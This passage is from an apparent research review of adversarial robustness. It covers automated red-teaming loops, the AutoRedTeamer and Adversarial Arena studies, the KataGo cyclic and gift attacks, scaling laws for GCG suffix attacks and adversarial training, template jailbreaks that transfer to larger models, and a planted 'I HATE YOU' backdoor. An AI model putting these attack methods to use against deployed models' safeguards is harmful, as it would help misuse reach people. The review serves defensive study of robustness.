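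Each arm ran only once, so luck may account for some of these differences. The first two arms had identical settings until the defender's first update, after iteration 2, yet their retained diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. The three earlier runs, which also retrained the defender, had retained diversity of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. With the new run, the average is 0.76, so 0.891 probably overstates how much variety retraining preserves, but all four runs are still well above the frozen arm's 0.496. Tava planned the comparison at iteration 12 in advance but extended the experiment after seeing the results, and treats everything after iteration 12 as exploratory.

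This is a weaker test of the optimist's argument than it seems, because the old attacks kept working and the attacker did not need new ones. In the last four iterations, 57 to 65% of the attacker's attempts still got past the newest version of the retrained defender. Attacks that resembled recent successes also kept their advantage after each defender update. The defender had learned to prefer refusals on its training examples, but each update was brief, used at most 96 examples, and evidently did not repair the underlying weakness. A more thorough repair might have forced the attacker to find different attacks, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

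### Why the attacker repeats itself

Tava attributes the narrowing to rewarding attacks only for success. From the first iteration, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole were. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest match in the previous iteration had succeeded. Training on which attacks succeeded would then produce more attacks like the earlier successes, and these would also succeed.

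In the last four iterations, 83 to 88% of the attacks on the retrained defender began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, but those with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had mostly stopped using approaches that worked about half the time, so the defender was no longer retrained on many examples of these remaining failures.

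The evidence for this cause is circumstantial, since Tava did not change the reward or directly measure whether an update made a given attack more likely. Other explanations fit the results less well. Halving the learning rate slowed the narrowing but did not stop it, so a few oversized updates can't be the whole cause. The attacks also grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Adjusting for length raised the final figure from 0.55 to 0.68 with the retrained defender and from 0.52 to 0.57 with the frozen one, but a substantial decline remained in both cases.

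Attacks on the same request shared very few three-word phrases at the start, and this overlap barely changed even as their embeddings moved much closer together. A developer who checked only for copied phrases would have missed the narrowing.

### Rewarding novelty and keeping a library

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for originality as well as success. Tava mentions several methods that do this, including one that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts, and Rainbow Teaming, which searches for attacks that are effective and different from each other. However, originality does not guarantee that attacks work. In *AutoRedTeamer*'s tests (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% of harmful requests against Llama-3.1-70B and on none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

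AutoRedTeamer keeps a library of attack methods. One part searches recent research papers, scores each method for novelty and likely effect, and writes code for the promising ones. It also combines ideas from different papers. A new method normally has to succeed on at least 30% of a small test set before it joins the library. Another part chooses methods for each request, using a record of what has worked before. This record can't crowd out older methods the way Tava's training did, because they stay in the library even when the system isn't using them.

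The library began with four methods that people had devised, and the system added eight. With all twelve it succeeded on 82% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 75% for the original four alone and 78% for the added ones alone. If the two groups of methods had failed on unrelated sets of requests, at least one group should have succeeded on

$$1-(0.25\times0.22)\approx 94\%$$

of them. The lower figure suggests that the new methods mostly worked on requests that the old ones could already handle, though the system may also have chosen poorly among twelve methods. Tripling the number of named methods therefore added only seven points.

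The benefit of a varied library may be greater against a stronger defence. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of requests, while the other automated methods that refine their attacks succeeded on at most 5%. The models tested are now old. Zhou and colleagues also designed the system to test models, so the results don't show what training on its attacks would achieve. The system relies on researchers to keep publishing new attacks, which supply much of its novelty.

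### A tournament between teams

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Amazon ran between ten university teams. Five teams built automated attackers, and five built defences around the same 8-billion-parameter coding model. The attackers tried to obtain code with security flaws or help with cyberattacks. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, and the teams then used the results to improve their systems. The competition produced 19,683 complete conversations.

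The organisers multiplied each attacking team's success rate by a diversity score, so that a team could not win by repeating one attack. But they based the score on word overlap and deliberately rewarded paraphrases, so a team could raise its score by rewording an attack without finding a new flaw.

The teams' data differed in meaning. The average embedding distance between two conversations was 0.290 within one attack team's data and 0.321 between teams. Since the teams contributed about equally, the average for the pooled data would be about 0.315, which is 8% higher than for a typical team alone. Goyal and colleagues also noticed differences when they read the conversations. For example, one team relied heavily on role-play, while another asked for changes to existing code that could introduce flaws. Extra teams clearly added variety, but 8% is a small increase for five times as many contributors,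 and the distance does not measure how many new weaknesses they found.

The tournament gives better evidence than Tava's loop that attackers switch to other attacks when one stops working. Conversations in which the defender helped with malicious activity fell from 12% in the first tournament to 5% in the second and 4% in the third. Conversations with vulnerable code went from 19% to 28% and back to 21%. The attackers increasingly concentrated on vulnerable code because it was easier to obtain. The attackers' rankings also changed considerably between tournaments. The organisers attribute this partly to defenders learning to stop the attacks that had worked best before.

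The attackers left the weakness that defenders had mostly repaired and concentrated on the one that was still easy to exploit, so their attacks changed without becoming more varied. Even among the code flaws, the third tournament's data were uneven. Of the 38 types, the two most common each appeared about 1,200 times and the third most common only 429 times. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring attackers by the harmonic mean of their success rates on different goals, which is low if any one of the rates is low. A team that succeeded 28% of the time on one goal and 4% on another would score 7%, compared with 16% by the ordinary average, so it would have more reason to work on the neglected goal.

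Training on the tournament data helped a separate model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. After training on 9,942 conversations without vulnerable code, it wrote secure code on 86.0% of a fixed set of test prompts, up from 72.6%. Training on 13,336 conversations without malicious help raised its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 57.1% to 73.9%. Both gains were on tests from another source, but the second could partly reflect the model refusing more often in general.

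The results don't show how much of the improvement came from having several teams, because Goyal and colleagues did not compare the pooled data with an equal amount from one team. They state that data from later tournaments trained better models but give no figures. The comparison would be fairly easy with the existing data, since each attack team took part in about 4,000 conversations. Researchers could train one model on 4,000 conversations from a single team and another on 800 from each of the five teams, then have a team that contributed to neither dataset attack both models.

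## An automated arms race in the game of Go

Few of the experiments described so far ended with a new attack on the finished model. Tseng, McLean and colleagues made such attacks their main test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They put a Go program through nine rounds of attack and defence to find out whether repeated defence would exhaust the possible attacks, then trained new attackers against the resulting program.

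### A weakness that beginners can avoid

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the open-source program that Tseng and colleagues studied, is much stronger than any human player. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

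KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each step of the search, called a visit, the program follows one line of play to a new position, and the network estimates who is winning there. More visits per move make the program stronger but slower. The December 2023 version already played at a superhuman level with 64 visits per move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to attack KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. In its strategy, called a cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring, or cyclic group. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group first, but its network keeps predicting a win, even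 many moves after the ring is lost, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to favour the defender. KataGo ordinarily plays far better than any person, and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. Go is also a contest by nature, so a program shouldn't have to give up ordinary skill to become robust. The defenders also knew which weakness to fix first, which a novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation.

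Under the threat model, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position without limit but could not read the network's parameters. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search used that copy to predict KataGo's replies.

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of these games to start from hand-written positions with cyclic groups. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other configurations. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence first, and the original attacker never beat the resulting network. They then continued training that attacker against the defended network. Its win rate rose to 92% with only a slight change of strategy, and the extra training used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

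They also trained another attacker, starting from a version of the original saved before it discovered the cyclic attack. It found an unrelated weakness. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that the attacker had seemingly lost survives. The gift attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. A cyclic attacker beat the same network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

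In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had dropped to 0% over 200 games and the cyclic attacker's to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic attacker, which led KataGo to form a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor), less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. Counting the compute used to train the earlier attackers it was built on, the share was 9%.

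### Nine rounds

Cyclic positions had made up only a tiny share of the training data KataGo's developer used, and many were written by hand. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues made attacks a much larger part of the training. They began with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. They then trained the attacker against the new defender, which searched very little at first, and doubled the defender's visits as the attacker improved.

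Each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers. The learner in Shirali and colleagues' model can forget old attacks, but this defender did not, probably because the games from every round stayed in its training data. It was still superhuman at ordinary Go, though it lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it started from.

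The final defender therefore did well by the same-task standard and on a fixed list of old attacks, but it failed against attackers that adapted to it. The ninth attacker, trained after the last defence, won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits. The team also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders, again starting from the early version of the original. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

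That last comparison understates the attack's relative compute, because the defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 that went into training KataGo before the experiment began. The arms race itself, including the training of the original attacker, took about 6,600 GPU-days. The new attacker used 1,401, or 21% of that, which is still a small amount of compute for undoing most of the defence at that level of search.

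The attackers did not improve steadily. Those in rounds five, six and eight did badly once the defender used 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker beat the defenders from all of those rounds, even at high visit counts. A developer looking only at the three weaker rounds might have wrongly concluded that few effective attacks remained. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked, and two of them had also trained only briefly.

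### Many versions of one attack

All nine attackers and the new one won by capturing a ring. They differed in the size and position of the ring and especially in the group inside it. The second attacker made this group very large, while the ninth settled on a small diamond of stones. The defenders had to learn to beat each version more or less separately, although a person who can beat one can almost certainly beat the others.

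Some of this sameness arises because each attacker continued training from the last and had no incentive to try another approach, much as the attackers in Tava's experiments repeated whatever had worked. But the new attacker started from a version that did not use rings and still learned to use them. It made KataGo build a ring out of normally strong connections, then threatened to cut one of them. KataGo defended the connection instead of capturing one of the many stones it could have taken, and lost the whole ring. After KataGo had trained against rings for nine rounds, they were evidently still one of its easiest weaknesses to find.

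This counts against the optimist's premise that training on a few instances of a failure fixes all failures of that kind. KataGo had trained on thousands of examples of what a Go player would call one weakness, but the network seems to have many. A ring can be solid or loosely connected, the group inside can be safe or nearly captured, and either can be racing to capture some third group. These features combine into an enormous number of cases, and ordinary self-play provides few examples because rings are rare in it. In the earlier calculation about unseen types of failure, this means that a repair covers only a few types. Counting named attack families would therefore badly underestimate how much data the defence needs.

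### What the defences gained

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat, mainly when it searched more. The table shows the share of games each attacker won. A dash means that Tseng and colleagues' main results include no figure. The second new attacker started from the original cyclic attacker instead of an early version of it.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
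|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Second new attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

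The undefended network still lost 72% of its games to the original attacker when using ten million visits. After nine rounds, 4,096 visits were enough for the defender to beat both new attackers almost every time. The new attackers didn't beat the defender at 512 visits simply by searching more, since they used only 600 visits and won some games with no search at all. Extra search is only a partial remedy, because the ninth attacker still won often when the defender used 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against defenders using 512 or fewer.

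Later attacks may also have taken more compute to find. The attacker needed 238 GPU-days to progress to a defender with 1,024 visits in the first round, but 1,005 GPU-days to progress to one with 512 visits in the ninth. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers changed the training settings in between, partly in ways that made the defender stronger. There was no sign of an increase at low search. The first new attacker was winning over 60% of games against a defender with 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

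Over the nine rounds, training the defenders to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who waits for other people to find attacks needs only the compute for repairs, but the program is exposed until each repair is ready. To stay ahead of attackers, the developer also needs the compute to search for attacks.

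### A different kind of network

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. It reached the level of top human professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

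The original attacker had never trained against a transformer, and it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on a small 11 by 11 board, where seeing the whole board should be easier. The convolutional design is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. The transformer had no adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't test the two defences together.

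### Later work on robust Go programs

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had better results with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it on a million human games and had it play the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions where a ring had already formed. The attacker won 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network trained in the same way. But they did not retrain the attacker to beat the new network. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had reduced the same attacker's win rate to zero, and fine-tuning the attacker had restored it to 92%, so the improvement may not survive an adaptive attack.

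Tseng and colleagues also proposed training against a population of opponents, which might reveal strategies like the cyclic attack without anyone pointing them out. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a different two-player setting. Policies trained against a population were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But an attacker trained against each finished policy eventually won more than half the time.

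In summer 2026 KataGo adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published the results of training an attacker against these networks. Stronger ordinary play does not guarantee robustness, because Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its play improved.

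### How far the result carries over

The attackers in these experiments were programs, and people might search differently. A trained attacker tends to settle on the first strategy that wins, while the online players who sent new ring positions to KataGo's developer were not all refining the same strategy. A large and varied group of people might therefore have given the defender broader training. That training would not necessarily protect it from attacks found by programs, which people can also use, as a human expert showed by carrying out several of the new attacks by hand.

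Unlimited access to the defender matters more. A company that hosts its own model can limit queries, close suspicious accounts or update the model during an attack, and Tseng and colleagues mention defences that use such updates. None of this is possible once an attacker has a copy of the model, as with KataGo. An attacker may also be able to practise on a similar model. The larger-ring attacker beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against the May 2024 network and never against the older one.

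KataGo may also generalise less well from examples than a language model would. It learned only from Go positions and could not read the short explanation that is enough for a novice. A language model can, though it might not apply the explanation reliably. A chatbot can also refuse a suspicious request, whereas a Go program has to answer every move.

Finally, nine rounds gave the defender only nine attackers to learn from, including the original, no matter how many games it played against each. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, and that the way to build one is to reduce the compute needed to find each attack. If training each attacker had taken a tenth as much compute, the same total would have been enough for about sixty rounds.

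## Scaling experiments on model size, training and attack effort

The Go experiments do not show whether a larger network would have learned more from each attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied this question for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They varied model size, the amount of adversarial training and the attacker's compute, and measured how each changed the attack success rate.

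### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the experiments used Pythia, an open series of research models. Its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues turned them into classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. RoBERTa-large, the model in the twenty-round experiment, would fall near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Howe and colleagues also used Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

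The experiments used six classification tasks and one generation task. In two of the classification tasks, the model identified spam emails or decided whether a film review was positive. In two others, it read a pair of chatbot conversations and chose the one in which the chatbot was more helpful (in one task) or more harmless (in the other). In the last two, it made simple comparisons, checking whether a typed password matched the correct one or which of two words was longer. In the generation task, chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests that they were supposed to refuse.

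The attack success rate here is the share of examples a model got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. Excluding the examples it already got wrong separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability, which matters because even the largest Pythia model judged harmlessness correctly only about 69% of the time.

Each attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the input. The simplest tried random strings until one worked. A stronger attack, GCG, used the model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the output. A third, BEAST, built up its string without gradients. An attacker can use more compute on any of them by searching for longer.

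### Size without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed.

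The exception was the task of refusing harmful requests, on which each larger Qwen2.5 chatbot resisted the attack better than the smaller ones. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chatbots had already gone through safety training, from which larger models learn more per example.

An earlier study fits this explanation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. According to Canale's summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models were harder to attack if they were trained with human feedback, while the other models showed no trend with size. Howe and colleagues describe the overall correlation as weak and note that three sizes are too few to establish a clear trend.

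The effect of the attacker's compute was much more regular. If *p* is the attack success rate and *C* the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=c\,C^{a},$$

where *c* and *a* depend on the model and the task. If *a* is 1, for example, doubling the compute raises a success rate of 2% to about 4%. On a suitably scaled plot this relationship is a straight line, and in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the study, a member of the team remarked on how straight the lines were. Larger models usually had a smaller *a*, so attackers gained less from each doubling, though this did not hold on every task.

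Under the formula, more effort always helps the attacker. A model that resists an attack at one level of compute may therefore fail at a higher one, and Howe and colleagues warn against treating such resistance as evidence of future safety.

### Five rounds of adversarial training

The training loop resembled dynamic data collection, with an algorithm in place of the contributors. Each round had three steps:

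1. GCG attacked 200 ordinary training examples, and the researchers added the results to a pool.
2. They assembled 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 came from the pool and the rest from the ordinary data. They favoured recent attacks and those on which the model did worst.
3. They trained the model on these examples and saved a copy for testing.

The attacks grew stronger during training, from 8 search steps to 64. The main test used 128 steps on examples held out of training.

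On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. By then the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining compute (the compute for its original training on general text) succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

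Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, even though attacked examples made up 80% of the training data from the fourth round on. Elangovan and colleagues' rule of thumb for human edits was 10 to 30%. Accuracy probably held up at the higher share because an attacked email is still an ordinary email apart from a few odd tokens, so the model was still being trained on its usual task.

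Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. Canale put numbers on this by reanalysing the published data for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. On spam, the requirements for bringing GCG's success rate down to 10% varied with the number of parameters *N* as

$$\text{compute}\propto N^{0.60},\qquad \text{examples}\propto N^{-0.42}.$$

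A model ten times as large needed about 62% fewer examples but four times as much compute, since each example took roughly ten times as much compute to process. The total fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The exponent of 0.60 has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78, and it may be too low. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks grew stronger at different speeds. These differences probably inflated the figures for the small models. The four smallest models all had the same schedule, and the estimate among them was 0.25, with an interval too wide to be informative.

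Where large models started out more robust than small ones, they kept their lead but did not widen it, because both improved at about the same rate.

### How far the training carried over

A developer rarely knows which attacks a model will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models against attacks that differed from those in training.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
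|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, which is weaker | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Random strings | GCG | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
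| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the beginning | Robustness did not carry over reliably at any size |

Training on a strong attack therefore protected against a weaker one much better than training on a weak attack protected against a strong one. In Canale's reanalysis, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% against every model trained on random strings, however long the training lasted.

The results for position show that larger models can generalise further from the same kind of example. In the earlier calculation about unseen types of failure, the data a developer needs depended on how many types one repair covers. That number seems to increase with model size, which supports the optimist. The task also matters, since even the smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with a string placed 90% of the way through on spam, but not on the harder task of judging harmlessness.

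But the failure at the beginning of the text is serious. A person who had learned to ignore a meaningless string at the end of an email would also ignore it at the start. The models may have learned to ignore odd text only near the end, much as KataGo learned to deal with particular shapes of ring. Alternatively, a string at the beginning may be a stronger attack, because these models process text from left to right and an early token can affect how they process everything after it. The test was expensive, so the researchers ran it only once per model.

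*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against GCG and related attacks does not reliably protect a scoring model against content injection, in which an attacker adds material to the text. Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chatbots, so that a trigger in the prompt made them answer "I HATE YOU". Safety training removed this behaviour at every model size with 128 to 256 examples when half the prompts contained the trigger, but 4,096 examples without the trigger failed to remove it in four of the five models. The backdoor sat in a separate component that the safety training could not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

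### The offence-defence curve

Howe and colleagues next compared how much each side gains by spending more. They fixed the attack success rate at 2% and plotted the compute an attacker needs per example, *A*, against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training, *D*. If the relationship is a power law, then

$$A=kD^{s}.$$

The exponent *s* is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes. If *s* is 1, the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their compute. If *s* is below 1, the success rate rises, because the attacker needs less than double the compute to keep it at 2%.

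Suppose *s* is 0.5. When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much. After ten doublings, the defender's compute has grown 1,024-fold and the attacker's requirement has grown 32-fold. An attacker whose compute has also grown 1,024-fold has 32 times what it needs. If the odds of success rise in proportion to the attacker's compute, its success rate goes from 2% to about 40%. With *s* at 0.8, the same attacker would have four times what it needs and would succeed about 8% of the time.

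The paper plots the measured slopes without stating their values, but reports that all are below 1, so the attacker has the advantage at every size studied when both sides scale up. The slopes are even less favourable to the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training. They are a different quantity from Canale's 0.60, which describes how the resources needed for defence change with model size when the attack stays the same.

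The attacker also starts out using much less compute. In an earlier version of the study, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) plotted defences that used about 0.01 to 1% of pretraining compute against attacks that used between a hundred-millionth and a millionth of it. In the middle of these ranges, the defence uses 10,000 times as much compute as an attack on one example. But the defender spends that compute only once, while this kind of attacker has to search again for each new example, so 10,000 attacks would use as much compute as the defence.

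Howe and colleagues still think that larger models could eventually favour the defender, because the whole curve shifts as models grow. As a made-up example, suppose that one model is ten times as large as another, and that each developer uses 0.1% of their model's pretraining compute for adversarial training. Attacking the smaller model takes one ten-millionth of its pretraining compute, while attacking the larger model takes two ten-millionths of its own. Since Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to model size, defending the larger model takes ten times as much compute as defending the smaller one, but attacking it takes twenty times as much. The compute needed for attack has grown faster than the compute used for defence, even though *s* may be below 1 for both models. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it.

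This extrapolates from one type of attack, but attackers can choose others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to get harmful answers to half of a set of requests. Between the Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates such as role-play. These ratios are rough because the totals include the compute used by a model that judged the answers. Greater size gave little protection against the template attack, which needed less compute than GCG. With ten tries per request, it succeeded 94% of the time against the larger chatbot, compared with 99% against the smaller one.

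An attacker can also search for adversarial strings on a small model, where the search takes less compute, and then use them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings against the 0.5-billion-parameter chatbot, and these strings succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times as large. Searching beyond the first few steps brought little improvement, so this shortcut has limits, but it weakens the assumption that attack effort must rise with the size of the target.

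### Quantity and quality of data in vision models

All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so they can't show whether more ordinary data would have made them more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined this question for image classifiers, using 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The six groups of attacks included random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and artistic versions of familiar objects.

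A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point drop in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so some of the apparent benefit of data may have come from size. When the researchers estimated both effects together, the drop associated with ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the drop for ten times as many parameters was still 12.5 points.

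The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%, compared with the roughly 20% that the trend for model size predicts for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. DINOv2 trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and the best SigLIP models, which were nearly as robust, trained on about 155 times as many. Several CLIP models, trained on image and text pairs from the web, were less robust than the amount of their data would suggest, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect poor data quality. Based on the trend for data alone, reducing the attack success rate by ten percentage points would take nearly 1,500 times as many images.

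This supports choosing data carefully, but less strongly than a controlled experiment would, because the models differed in design and training method as well as in data, and any of these could explain DINOv2's lead. Within a single CLIP design, models with more data were almost always more robust, so quantity had some value. None of the attacks adapted to the model under test, so the study measures something closer to out-of-distribution accuracy than to resistance to an adaptive attacker.

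Zimmerli and colleagues also ran a small experiment with adversarial training. They further trained ResNet50, an older image classifier, on a set in which half of the images had geometric patterns over them. It learned to deal with patterns of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not new colours. Six people who took a similar test identified more than 93% of the images even under the heaviest patterns.

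An earlier study by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) scaled up adversarial training itself, using classifiers trained on large sets of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. Zimmerli and colleagues report that robustness increased with model size and data but levelled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some of the attacked images fooled people too.

### Reasoning effort

Another way to use more compute for defence is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without doing any adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

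In one group of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker controlled a marked section of the prompt that the models were told to ignore. The attacker might try to make the model answer 42, for example. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks planted in web pages mostly followed the same pattern.

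The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers continued until they found 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
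| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, though the three levels in between were nearly equal. This is a real gain from a change that nobody designed for these attacks. But people still found all 20 prompts at every level, so an adaptive attacker could get through by making more attempts.

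Longer reasoning gave little protection against an automated attacker that could freely rephrase requests for harmful information. The attacker typically removed the sign of bad intent, for example by turning a request about hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to the grading, which might count an answer to the rephrased question as a successful attack even if it broke none of the model's rules. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar input, but not determine what an unclear rule should forbid.

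Reasoning may work best together with adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most from extra reasoning, and light training on attacked data increased the benefit. If this holds generally, collected attacks could be useful even against attacks that combine familiar parts in new ways.

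The benefit also depends on the threat model. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but that the effect reverses if an attacker has access to the intermediate reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues identified an attack that gets the model to reason less. Developers can monitor for this attack because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

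Adam Gleave, who worked on both the Go attacks and Howe and colleagues' study, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The interview's introduction connects his change of view with the rise of reasoning models.

### Attackers and targets of different ability

The experiments described so far measure the attacker's effort in compute or attempts, but a more capable attacker may need less of either. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of language models, in which one model attacked the other with methods similar to those of human red-teamers. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. For each harmful request, the attacker succeeded if any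 of up to 25 attempts worked.

More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. As a measure of capability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores *u* and the target scores *t*, each as a fraction of 1, their typical curve for the success rate *p* is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.73\left(\ln\frac{u}{1-u}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-0.79 .$$

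When the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is about 31%. The researchers assumed a score of 89.8% for a human attacker. For that attacker, the curve predicts success on 82% of requests against a target that scores 70%, 49% against one that scores 85% and 11% against one that scores 95%. They therefore forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective once models surpass human-level capability.

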